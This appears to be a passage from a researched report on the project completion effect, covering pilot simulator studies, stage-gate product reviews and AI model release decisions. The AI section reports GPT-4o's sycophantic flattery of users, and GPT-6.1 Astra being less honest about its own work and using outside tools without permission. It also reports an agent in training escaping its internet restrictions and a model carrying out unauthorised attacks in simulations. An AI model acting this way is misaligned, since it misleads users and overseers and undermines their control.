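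Pilots who met the weather early continued for longer than those who met it late. The completion effect and the sunk cost effect both predict the opposite, since the late group had flown farther and was closer to its destination. The early group also estimated the weather more optimistically, and less experienced pilots flew farther into it. Wiegmann and colleagues conclude that poor judgement of the conditions is at least part of the problem.

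This makes it hard to read the accident reports as proof that pilots press on because they are nearly there. It doesn't rule out a completion effect, because a pilot could want to finish and still divert sooner after recognising the danger. A simulator may also weaken the desire to arrive, since nobody is waiting at the destination and diverting doesn't delay the pilot's return home.

A more recent experiment came closer to the usual prediction. In *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), 36 licensed pilots flew two simulated flights, one along a coast as the weather deteriorated and the other over mountains as cloud built up underneath. Pilots broke the rules for visual flight in 42 percent of the flights. On the coastal flight, pilots who had already flown farther were more likely to continue.

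The two experiments also produced different results on experience. In 2002, the less experienced pilots continued for longer, whereas in 2024 the pilots who continued tended to be more active and better qualified, and they saw the risks differently and tolerated more of them. These differences make it unwise to assume that pilots generally become bolder as they approach their destination. The 2024 result is described as an effect of prior commitment, but a pilot who has flown farther along a fixed route is also closer to the end of it.

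A simulator study could quite easily separate the effect of distance flown from the effect of distance remaining. All the pilots would meet bad weather after flying 50 kilometres, but some would be on a 100 kilometre route with 50 kilometres left, and others would be on a 60 kilometre route with 10 left. An airfield at the same distance from both groups would keep the difficulty of diverting equal.

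### Which studies best isolate nearness?

The table ranks the studies, best first, by how well they separate nearness to completion from the other factors that usually accompany it. The ranking does not reflect overall quality.

| Rank | Research | What remains mixed with nearness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wiegmann and colleagues | Distance already flown | Pilots diverted sooner when bad weather came late |
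| 2 | *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* | Distance already flown | Pilots who had flown farther were more likely to continue on the coastal flight |
| 3 | Rhoda and Pawlak | Cost of turning away, other planes, crew workload | Pilots flew through far more heavy storms near the airport |
| 4 | Batt and O'Hare | Distance back, changing weather, unreported diversions | Flights into cloud peaked in the last fifth of the route |
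| 5 | Rhoda and colleagues | Altitude, room to manoeuvre, cost of turning away | Arriving pilots flew through much more rain than those passing overhead |
| 6 | Keil and colleagues | Past investment, project trouble, hindsight | Arguments about completion were strongly associated with escalation |
| 7 | Berente and colleagues | Nearly everything that changes during a project | Reasons for continuing changed after approval |

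The simulator experiments rank highest because researchers controlled when the bad weather arrived. The 2002 experiment comes first because its pilots met the weather at two planned points in the same kind of flight. Rhoda and Pawlak could arguably rank above both, since their data nearly rule out past investment as an explanation, but the drawbacks of turning away grow so sharply near a runway that they could produce much of the result by themselves. The two studies of actual projects come last. A company could gather better evidence by recording the estimated completion, money spent, remaining cost and expected value at every decision to continue or stop, and by keeping the records of the projects it stopped.

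## Is the last review before launch the weakest at stopping bad projects?

The last review before launch will usually stop the smallest share of the projects it considers, because earlier reviews have already removed many of the bad ones. That doesn't make it weak, since a weak review is one that lets through a large share of the bad projects that reach it. The evidence so far can't show whether the last review does this more than earlier ones. There is good reason to suspect that it does, because people are more willing to continue projects that are nearly finished and also seem more likely to hide bad news about them. But in an experiment that followed one failing product through successive reviews, people were much more willing to stop it just before launch than at an earlier review.

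### Stop rate and miss rate

A gate's stop rate is the share of all projects reviewed there that are stopped, and its miss rate is the share of bad projects reviewed there that get through. A company can calculate its stop rates from meeting minutes, but to calculate a miss rate it has to know which projects were bad.

Suppose 100 projects reach a company's first gate, and 50 of them are bad. The reviewers stop 60 percent of the bad projects and 10 percent of the good ones, or 35 in all. Suppose also that 40 projects remain by the last gate, and 4 of them are bad. This is roughly the mix that two more gates with the same skill would leave, about 3 bad projects and 36 good ones. The table shows what happens if the last reviewers are as good as the first ones, and if they are half as likely to stop a project of either kind. The fractions are averages over many such batches.

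| | First gate | Last gate, same skill | Last gate, half the power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects reviewed | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad projects among them | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad projects stopped | 30 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Good projects stopped | 5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Stop rate | 35% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The stop rate falls from 35 to 15 percent even though the reviewers are no less skilled. Venture capital investors may likewise drop a smaller share of start-ups in later rounds because the weak ones are already gone. An executive who saw only the two stop rates might wrongly conclude that the company had become reluctant to stop projects close to launch.

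The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the earlier gates had let through more bad projects, so that 16 of the 40 at the last gate were bad, and the last reviewers caught only 30 percent of them instead of 60 percent. They would stop 4.8 bad projects and 1.2 good ones, which is again 6 out of 40. A stop rate of 15 percent is therefore consistent with missing either 40 or 70 percent of bad projects.

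The miss rate is a better measure, but it is also easy to misread, because the bad projects that reach the last gate are the ones earlier reviewers missed. Suppose 30 of the 50 bad projects at the first gate have obvious faults, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and 20 have subtle faults, which they catch 15 percent of the time. They stop 30 bad projects, as before, and 17 of the 20 that survive have subtle faults. Equally able reviewers would stop only about 5 of those 20 at the next gate. The miss rate would rise from 40 to 74 percent without any completion effect, unless new evidence had made the subtle faults easier to see.

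### Reasons to expect a weak last gate

Conlon and Garland's students seemed to take bad news as seriously near the end of a project as at the start. Even if reviewers do the same, the completion effect could raise the miss rate. In the last column of the table, the miss rate rises because the reviewers are more lenient, though they are no worse at telling good projects from bad.

Garland and Conlon cite a report by Drummond on a real project that was abandoned, where a major factor in the decision was how incomplete the project was. If incompleteness makes a project easier to stop, stopping is harder at the last review, when little work remains. This is a single case, though, and a project with a lot of work left usually has a lot of cost left too, which could also explain the decision.

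The low remaining cost near the end also makes miss rates harder to measure, because a project that reviewers should have stopped at the first gate may be worth finishing by the last one. An investigator who labels the project bad at every gate because it will lose money overall will count a sensible approval at the last gate as a miss.

By the last gate, a company may also have set a launch date, booked advertising and made promises to retailers. Stopping then disappoints people outside the company, and the manager who stops the launch has to explain the decision to them. It seems plausible that these commitments make reviewers less willing to stop a project, but none of the studies discussed here measures that effect. Such commitments can also come well before the last gate, since companies sometimes announce products years before they are ready.

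### Bad news that never reaches the reviewers

Reviewers can only react to bad news they are told. Jensen, Conlon and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Completion*, asked whether decision makers are more willing to conceal negative information about a project when it is nearly finished. They ran three studies, one with groups and two with individuals. One used qualitative data and the others used quantitative data. The studies linked a project's level of completion both to further investment and to a tendency to conceal negative information.

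The size of the difference is less certain. A blog post, *Your project teams may be hiding problems and negative information* (2011), reports that 81 percent of decision makers were likely to hide negative information when a project was 90 percent complete, compared with 37.5 percent when it was 10 percent complete. The participants were undergraduates at George Washington University. These figures are second-hand, and the post doesn't specify which of the three studies they come from. The groups may also have been quite small, since 13 out of 16 and 6 out of 16 would give these percentages, though larger groups could too.

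If the figures are roughly right, concealment could weaken the last review a lot without any change in the reviewers. Suppose reviewers stop 60 percent of bad projects when they hear the bad news, but only 10 percent when they don't, because a bad project then looks like a good one. If teams hide the news 37.5 percent of the time, reviewers miss about 59 percent of bad projects. If teams hide it 81 percent of the time, reviewers miss about 80 percent.

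This could also reconcile a weak last gate with Conlon and Garland's result. They told every student about the rival, so their experiments could test only how people react to news they have received. A company's reviewers could treat bad news the same way at every stage and still approve more bad projects at the end because the project team has stopped reporting it.

Project teams also hide bad news earlier in a project, so concealment makes the last review the weakest only if it gets worse as the project proceeds. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, researchers reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that the managers wrote biased reports 60 percent of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40 percent of the reports made the project look better than it was. Those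 figures don't distinguish early reports from late ones. If reports are about equally rosy throughout a project, they weaken every review and not the last one in particular.

The article also explains that employees who expect to be blamed tend to postpone bad news as well as play it down. This could make the last gate either better or worse at stopping bad projects. Some of the postponed news may come out at that gate, because testing has exposed the problem or because the team would rather confess before launch than after. The rest may not come out until customers have the product.

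Hiding a problem is also easier in an experiment than in most companies, because a student with an imaginary project doesn't have to hide it from testers, accountants and colleagues in other departments. But she has less reason to hide it, since she has no salary or reputation to protect. It is hard to guess which difference matters more.

### Reasons to expect a strong last gate

Reviewers usually know most about a product at the last review before launch. In *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt (1996) notes that companies have to make early decisions without very reliable information, and that forecasts become more accurate as a product approaches the market. At the first review, reviewers may have only a description and a guess about demand. By the last one, they have a working product, test results and a much firmer estimate of what each unit costs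 to make. They still have to rely on sales forecasts, because there are no real sales figures until after launch.

Schmidt points out that costs generally rise through development and that commercialisation, the stage that brings the product to market, costs the most. In the imaginary project he gave his participants, the engineers had finished their work by the last gate, but the company had spent only 3.675 million dollars, less than a quarter of the total cost. It needed another 12 million to launch.

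A bill of that size gives reviewers a new reason to ask whether the product is any good. It also weakens the assumption that the completion effect is strongest at the last review, because a project's engineering can be nearly complete when much of the investment is still to come. It isn't obvious which kind of completion affects reviewers. A software company that can release its product at almost no cost has no large bill to prompt reviewers to question the product, so its last review may be weaker than that of a company that has to build a factory.

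A higher miss rate at the last gate can even make sense. In the worked example, halving the reviewers' power to stop projects at the last gate lets through 1.2 more bad projects and 1.8 more good ones, so the company gains unless a bad launch loses more than 1.5 times what a good one earns. At the first gate, the same change would let through 15 more bad projects and only 2.5 more good ones, so the company would gain only if a good project were worth over six times what a bad one wastes.

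When earlier gates work well, most projects that reach the last gate are good, so strict reviewers there will mainly stop good ones. This is a reason for leniency unless a bad launch can do enormous damage, for example by injuring customers. In that case, the last gate should be the strictest, even if reviewers rarely find a project to stop.

### One failing product at three gates

Schmidt's dissertation contains the most direct evidence. He recruited 285 people from executive MBA programmes, averaging 7.2 years of professional experience, and asked them to manage a new car sensor at an imaginary electronics company. Top management required the sensor to make a profit and win 30 percent of its market. Participants decided whether to continue after an early assessment of the market and technology, after development and testing, and after launch. Schmidt offered 200 dollars to whoever made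 the best decisions, which by his standard meant stopping before launch.

Everyone received the same figures, which got worse each time. They were forecasts at the first two reviews and actual results at the third.

| | After early assessment | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $24.5 million | $21.5 million | $17.1 million |
| Annual profit | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | loss of $1.5 million |
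| Market share | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Already spent | $0.5 million | $3.675 million | $15.675 million |
| Cost to continue | $3.175 million | $12 million | $0.25 million |
| Would continue | about 77% | 36% | about 42% |

Participants answered at all three reviews, even if they had already voted to stop. Since the sensor was failing by management's standard each time, the share who would continue is effectively a miss rate, and the easier cases didn't drop out along the way. It fell by more than half between the early review and the one before launch. (One sentence in Schmidt's results describes a different pattern, but his graph and his other percentages agree with the table.)

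This result is the opposite of what we would expect if the last review were the weakest. But it is only weak evidence against the claim, because too much else changed between the two reviews. At the review before launch, the forecasts were worse and the next payment was almost four times as large. Participants also saw the reviews in the same order, so by the second one they had watched the forecasts get worse.

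Continuing at the early review also may not have been a mistake. The expected market share was only two points below the target. If the annual profit figures leave out development and launch costs, the company would have spent about 15 million dollars more to earn 2.2 million a year, recovering its money in about seven years. Some investors would accept that, particularly since spending the next 3 million would give them more information about the product. At the review before launch, recovering the remaining 12 million would have taken about 17 years. Many of the 77 percent who continued at the early review may have made a reasonable choice, so that figure may understate how well the early review stops bad projects.

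The last review was better at stopping bad projects than the early one, but more than a third of these experienced people would still have paid 12 million dollars to launch a product with forecast profits of 0.7 million a year.

Schmidt concludes that stopping a product before launch is often difficult, because commitment falls quickly at first and then levels off. He adds that people may want to launch a nearly complete product however bleak its chances. But commitment levelled off after the launch, so this is weak evidence about the last review before it.

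The answers after launch suggest that people pay a lot of attention to the next payment. Participants were about as willing to continue as before, even though the sensor had gone from a small expected profit to an actual loss. The cost of continuing had fallen from $12 million to $250,000, which may have offset the worse news. But keeping a product that loses $1.5 million a year costs far more than $250,000.

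In the same experiment, Schmidt let some participants choose which sensor to develop and told others that they had taken over the project from somebody else. At the early review, 84 percent of those who had chosen the sensor would continue, compared with 69 percent of those who had inherited it. At the review before launch, the two groups' decisions no longer differed reliably, though those who had chosen the sensor still reported feeling more committed. If this holds in companies, the wish to defend an earlier choice is more of a problem at early gates than at the last one.

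The appeal of an innovative product lasted longer. Some participants read that the sensor was highly innovative and others read that it was only slightly better than the existing one, but both groups saw the same forecasts. Before launch, 43 percent of the first group would continue the project, compared with 30 percent of the second. The first group may have believed that an innovative product could do better than expected, which isn't unreasonable, but the forecasts gave them no reason to expect more money from it.

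The experiment probably leaves out much of what would make a real last review weak. There were no colleagues who had worked on the sensor for years, and nobody had a reason to hide the bad figures. Schmidt did include some outside pressure by telling participants that the company's president had announced the sensor at a press conference and that car makers were excited about it. But they learned this at the early review, so the experiment can't show what happens when such promises build up just before a launch.

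### How companies review projects at each gate

Companies appear to put more effort into late reviews than early ones. According to NC State's *Finding Good Ideas*, Schmidt, Sarangee and Montoya studied the review practices of 425 members of an association for product developers in 2009. They looked at the initial screen, the review before development and testing, and the review before launch. Reviews involved more criteria and more reviewers as projects progressed.

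Neither the number of criteria nor the size of the review team was associated with how well new products performed, so having more people ask more questions at the last gate is not good evidence that the gate is strong. Performance was associated only with how skillfully reviewers used their criteria, and when the researchers considered each gate separately, they found a reliable association only at the initial screen. Montoya concludes that good evaluations later on matter less to a product's success.

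This doesn't show that reviewers at the last gate accomplish little. Finding a reliable association at one gate and not at another doesn't establish that the two gates differ, because the weaker association may have only just fallen short. The amount of money at stake could also explain the result. In a series of gates, the share of bad projects that reach the market is the product of all the miss rates. If 50 bad projects face four gates that each miss 40 percent, about 1.3 will reach the market. If any one of the four gates misses 70 percent instead, about 2.2 will, whether that gate is the first or the last.

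A weak first gate wastes more money than a weak last gate. It sends 15 extra bad projects into development, and the company pays for work on all of them until a later gate stops them. A weak last gate wastes only the cost of launching about one more bad project. Screening projects well at the start could therefore matter more to a company's overall results, even if the last gate were worse at stopping bad projects.

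The research also found that companies review radical projects more often than incremental ones (updates of existing products), and that fewer radical projects survive. Schmidt's participants, however, were more willing to continue with the innovative sensor. These findings are compatible because he gave both sensors identical forecasts, whereas radical projects in real companies probably have worse prospects on average. But managers also apply fewer criteria to radical projects and use them less skilfully, so the lower survival rate could mean that reviewers stop more bad radical projects or more good ones.

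### Has anyone measured the miss rate at each gate?

None of the field studies discussed here measures how many bad projects get past each gate. Schmidt's experiment comes closest, but it follows one imaginary product and doesn't separate the gate's effect from that of the forecasts and costs that came with it. The 2009 research compares reviews at three gates but doesn't report what share of bad projects each one missed.

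This question is hard to answer mainly because nobody finds out what would have happened to a stopped project. A company can check whether the products it launched made money. If it stopped 6 others, it can only guess how many would have failed, and the reviewers who stopped them have a strong incentive to guess all 6.

Failure rates after launch help set a minimum for the share of bad projects that the last review misses. Schmidt collects several estimates of new-product failure rates, ranging from 33 percent in two Canadian provinces to about 45 percent in England. Suppose the last review stops 15 of 100 projects, and 40 percent of the remaining 85, or 34 projects, fail in the market. Even if all 15 stopped projects were bad, the review missed 34 of 49 bad projects, or 69 percent. If some of the 15 were good, it missed a larger share.

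The same calculation gives a very different answer if the gate stops more projects. With a stop rate of 40 percent and the same failure rate, the miss rate could be as low as 38 percent. Estimating the miss rate from published failure rates therefore requires knowing how often companies stop projects at the last gate.

Reviewers can also be right to approve a product that later fails. If a launch has a 60 percent chance of earning 10 million dollars and a 40 percent chance of losing 5 million, it is worth 4 million on average, and a sensible company will approve it. If a company launched only products like this, 40 percent of them would fail even though every approval was sound. Some failures come from events after the launch that no reviewer could have foreseen.

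High failure rates can't show which gate is weakest either, because every product that failed in the market had also passed the initial screen, when stopping it would have cost the company almost nothing.

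## Does the effect bear on decisions to release AI models?

The completion effect could influence decisions to release AI models, because developers make those decisions when nearly all the work is done. But no public case shows that it has. Once a developer has paid to train a model, releasing it costs little and may earn a lot, so the developer would face pressure to launch even if nobody cared about finishing for its own sake. Developers also sometimes stop late, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved a model days or weeks before its planned launch.

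### Where the release decision sits

Developers train a large AI model in stages. Pretraining teaches it general skills from huge amounts of text and other data. Later training shapes how it behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. Developers then test a nearly final version for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and for alignment, or how well the model does what people intend. By then, they have already paid for the training.

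In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages in releasing a model. Researchers first keep the model in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Staff then use it inside the company, which tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Finally, OpenAI releases it to customers with protections against misuse. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. A Safety Advisory Group advises on the risks, senior executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

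In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles the most serious risks.

A release review is the last check before customers get a model, but people have often used the model for real work by then. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays a report that unreleased models at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are far more capable than their public ones. It also links unreleased models to major safety incidents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. A release review comes too late to prevent such harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

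Stopping a release late is also less painful than abandoning the radar-blank plane, because an AI developer that withholds a model can still use it internally for programming and research.

### Adding harm to the continuation rule

The continuation rule weighs expected value (*pV*) less remaining cost (*R*) against what the company could recover by stopping (*S*). If *H* is the expected harm to outsiders, a developer that takes full account of that harm should continue when

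*pV* − *R* − *H* > *S*

For a finished model, the chance of completion is close to one and the remaining cost is close to zero. If the company would gain nothing by withholding the model, the rule becomes *V* > *H*, where *V* already accounts for the cost of running it. A model that would earn more than it costs to run is therefore worth releasing unless the harm outweighs that profit. Safeguards add to the running cost, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power.

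Expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, so it can be large even when harm is unlikely. A 1 percent chance of $80 billion in damage is an expected harm of $800 million. A developer usually bears only part of this, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. If it bears a share *k* and ignores the rest, it will release the model whenever *V* > *kH*. One example of a lawsuit that could make a developer bear some of the harm is California's against OpenAI, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

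The table gives an invented example in which the developer bears 10 percent of the harm. Figures are in millions of dollars, and earnings are net of any delay or retraining costs.

| Choice | Earnings | Expected harm | Gain to the developer | Gain if all harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the full model | 500 | 800 | 420 | −300 |
| Release it without its riskiest features | 450 | 200 | 430 | 250 |
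| Hold it and retrain | 420 | 100 | 410 | 320 |
| Abandon it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only choices were to release the full model or abandon it, a self-interested developer would release it even if nobody felt attached to it, although society as a whole would be better off if it didn't. With all four choices available, the same developer would remove the riskiest features, because that would leave it 10 million dollars better off than releasing the full model. If it still released the full model, a completion effect might be one reason.

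The decision also depends on when the developer makes it. If training costs $450 million and hasn't started, even the developer's most profitable choice would lose $20 million, so it wouldn't train the model. Once it has paid for the training, the same choice gains $430 million. The expected harm is the same at both points, and only the remaining cost has changed.

The table leaves out benefits to customers beyond the price they pay, such as a cheaper cure for a disease. Large enough benefits could justify a release that looks harmful in the table. Expected harm is also much harder to estimate than earnings, and a developer that wants to launch has an incentive to guess low.

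### When testers' doubts did not stop a launch

The best-documented case of a launch that went ahead despite warnings is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

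OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, safety tests, and hands-on trials by experienced staff. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no pre-launch test was designed to measure sycophancy.

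The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update because of those doubts alone. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

This mistake happened at the final review, but OpenAI says it launched the update because users reacted positively. Its account doesn't suggest that anyone wanted to launch because the update was nearly finished. Reviewers may trust numbers more than a vague feeling, in which case they could make the same mistake early in a project. The people who decided to launch knew about the testers' doubts, so concealment doesn't explain the decision either.

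The fault was also subtle. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Equally careful reviewers at an earlier stage might have examined each change separately and found nothing wrong.

Hindsight makes the testers' warning look stronger than it may have looked at the time. If testers had vague doubts about 10 of a company's 20 updates, and only one of those 10 was bad, stopping all 10 would block nine good updates to prevent one bad one. That could still be the right policy if the bad update did enough damage, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

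The launch was also fairly easy to undo. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A company that can withdraw a product this quickly can reasonably approve it on weaker evidence than an aircraft maker would need. But withdrawing the update doesn't help someone who has already acted on bad advice, and a developer that lets people download a model can't recall the copies.

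Earlier reports describe more direct pressure to launch on time. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had days to check new models, down from months. Business Today reports that OpenAI has since added safety requirements that could slow its releases. Even if the reports of rushed tests are accurate, they are not evidence of a completion effect, because a fixed launch date can rush people who have no particular wish to finish.

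### Models that developers held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer cancelling a model shortly before release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026, but on 28 September Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the release. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

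The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to "model laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes hard. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The reviewers therefore acted on bad news about a nearly finished model with obvious commercial appeal, which is evidence that a final review before release can stop such a model.

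But OpenAI may have lost less by stopping than it seems. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra income from the new version. It could also apply what it had learned to later models, and Zeff reports that it planned to work on the safety of future models instead. The head of a company with a single product would find it much harder to stop.

OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop. On 25 September, it had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, and the company was under growing scrutiny. Another incident with a newly released model could have been very expensive. In the continuation rule, this scrutiny raises *k*, the share of the harm that comes back to the developer.

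Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also held models back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published that day that setbacks to internal and commercial launches had caused "costly delays". Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the company held the models back because safeguards weren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse.

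Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's timetable, and that the company still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The post also cites Amodei's October statement that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and probably lost much of its lead of several months over its rivals as a result.

It isn't clear that investors punish such restraint. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches says that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the pause, but it is a reason to doubt that every delay hurts a developer's share price.

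Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in the same year, but a company may shelve a model because it is too expensive to run or not good enough to sell. Unless safety was the reason, Google's decision is not evidence that reviewers will stop an unsafe model.

### Choices between finishing and abandoning

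In most experiments on completion, people can only finish the project or abandon it. AI developers can also delay a model's release, restrict the model or train it further, so they can act on a warning without abandoning a finished model.

In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra with its strongest cyber features restricted. According to Mint, the company had said that the model reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human help. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model was also more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* page.

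A restricted release is hard to count as a success or a failure of the last gate. If a developer restricts ten dangerous models and stops none, its stop rate is zero, even though its reviewers may have prevented most of the harm. Its miss rate depends on whether the restricted versions were still too dangerous to release, which outsiders rarely know enough to judge.

A developer can also pause work and resume it later. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that both resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI had added two independent barriers, either of which would have prevented that escape, but it admitted that future models might find other gaps. Nobody at the company had to give up a project to approve this pause, so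 it provides little evidence of whether they would be willing to.

These extra choices could weaken a completion effect or hide it. A team determined to launch may find it easier to accept restrictions than to abandon its model, and the restrictions may be enough. But it might settle for weak restrictions to finish on time. Cho and Critcher's experiments suggest that people dislike a route that undoes their progress, so the team might resist retraining even when retraining would be better.

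### Why the public cases can't isolate a completion effect

Isolating a completion effect would require comparing decisions about models with the same expected earnings, harm and remaining cost but different distances from the finish. The public cases don't allow this. Near a launch, the remaining cost is low, the test results have arrived, competitors may be about to release something better, and the developer may have promised customers a date. Any of these could change the decision.

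Competition also works differently here than in Conlon and Garland's experiments. A superior rival product made their students less willing to continue, as it should. But an AI developer that expects a rival to overtake it in a few months may want to launch sooner, because its model will be worth less later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

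The public cases are also unrepresentative. GPT-6.1 Astra had a name and a planned launch date, so its cancellation was news. When a developer abandons a model halfway through training, outsiders may never hear that it existed. This could make late stops look more common, compared with early ones, than they are. Launches can skew the picture the other way, because people usually hear about a tester's overruled doubts only when the product goes wrong.

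Business Today also reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety. That would be a real problem, but a different one from the project completion effect. An executive who releases a dangerous model to make money is still pursuing the project's original goal, whereas after goal substitution the same executive would release it even if it were likely to lose money.

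### Does harm to others weaken the wish to continue?

In the experiments on completion, the company usually loses only its own money if it makes a mistake. A bad AI release can hurt other people, which might make reviewers more careful. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea, but for money already spent rather than closeness to completion.

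Participants read everyday stories and rated how likely they would be to continue, from 0 to 100. In one story, the participant has taken a niece and nephew to the cinema, using either 50 dollars' worth of tickets or free vouchers. Five minutes in, either the film proves boring or one of the children is terrified. The sunk cost effect is measured as how much more willing people are to stay when they paid for the tickets than when they used free vouchers.

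| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | A reliable sunk cost effect without harm, but not with it |
| Second | 130 | No reliable difference between stories with and without harm |
| Third | 181 | An effect of 9.83 points without harm and 4.29 with it |

For the third experiment, Hamzagic and colleagues kept the eight stories that had produced the clearest sunk cost effects and used a statistical method that weighs the evidence for two competing hypotheses. The evidence favoured a smaller effect when harm was involved, by about 28 to 1. A more conventional analysis of the same data fell just short of the usual standard for a reliable difference (*p* = 0.067). Given these results and the failed replication, the finding is plausible but not very secure.

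The experiments more consistently showed that people were much less willing to continue at all when it would hurt someone. This happened in all three, whatever the participant had paid. The continuation rule predicts this when *H* gets bigger, even if people are no less biased. A reviewer could take harm seriously in this way and still be too keen to finish.

Hamzagic and colleagues' stories also differ from an AI release in ways that probably matter. In the cinema story, the harm is certain and the child is in the next seat, while the harm from an AI model may be unlikely, come months later and affect strangers. People find that kind of harm easier to ignore, so the result could overstate how much the prospect of harm would restrain a developer.

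Hamzagic and colleagues expect the opposite result when stopping would harm others, since people would then have another reason to continue. This could easily apply to AI developers. Someone who believes that a model will help doctors, or that a delay would give a less careful competitor the lead, may see withholding the model as the harmful choice. WPXI quotes Amodei arguing that halting AI development altogether would be undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Such beliefs may be right, but they mean that concern for others won't always make a developer more willing to stop.

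None of the experiments discussed here tests whether harm to others reduces the completion effect. The closest evidence comes from Jensen and colleagues, who found that people seem more likely to hide bad news when a project is nearly finished. Hiding bad news can hurt others, but as Hamzagic and colleagues point out, that research left the harm implicit and didn't compare it with a harmless version. A direct test could describe a product as 10 or 90 percent complete, with the same remaining cost either way, and tell only some participants that it might injure customers.

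### Safety cases before training continues

If stopping at the final decision before release saves almost nothing, a developer could make more of its decisions earlier. On 28 September 2026, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

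Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework for them.

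Deciding earlier changes the costs in the continuation rule. In the invented example, before training began, the developer's own interests favoured stopping. Halfway through training, with 225 million dollars left to pay, its most profitable choice would be to continue, for a gain of 205 million. Stopping after a review at that point would save more money than stopping just before launch, but the developer would still prefer to continue. So the requirement would help only if somebody enforced it when the documentation wasn't good enough.

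Reviewers would also know less at that stage, because a partly trained model may not yet show the dishonesty or disregard for limits that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability. An earlier review is therefore a poor substitute for testing the finished model.

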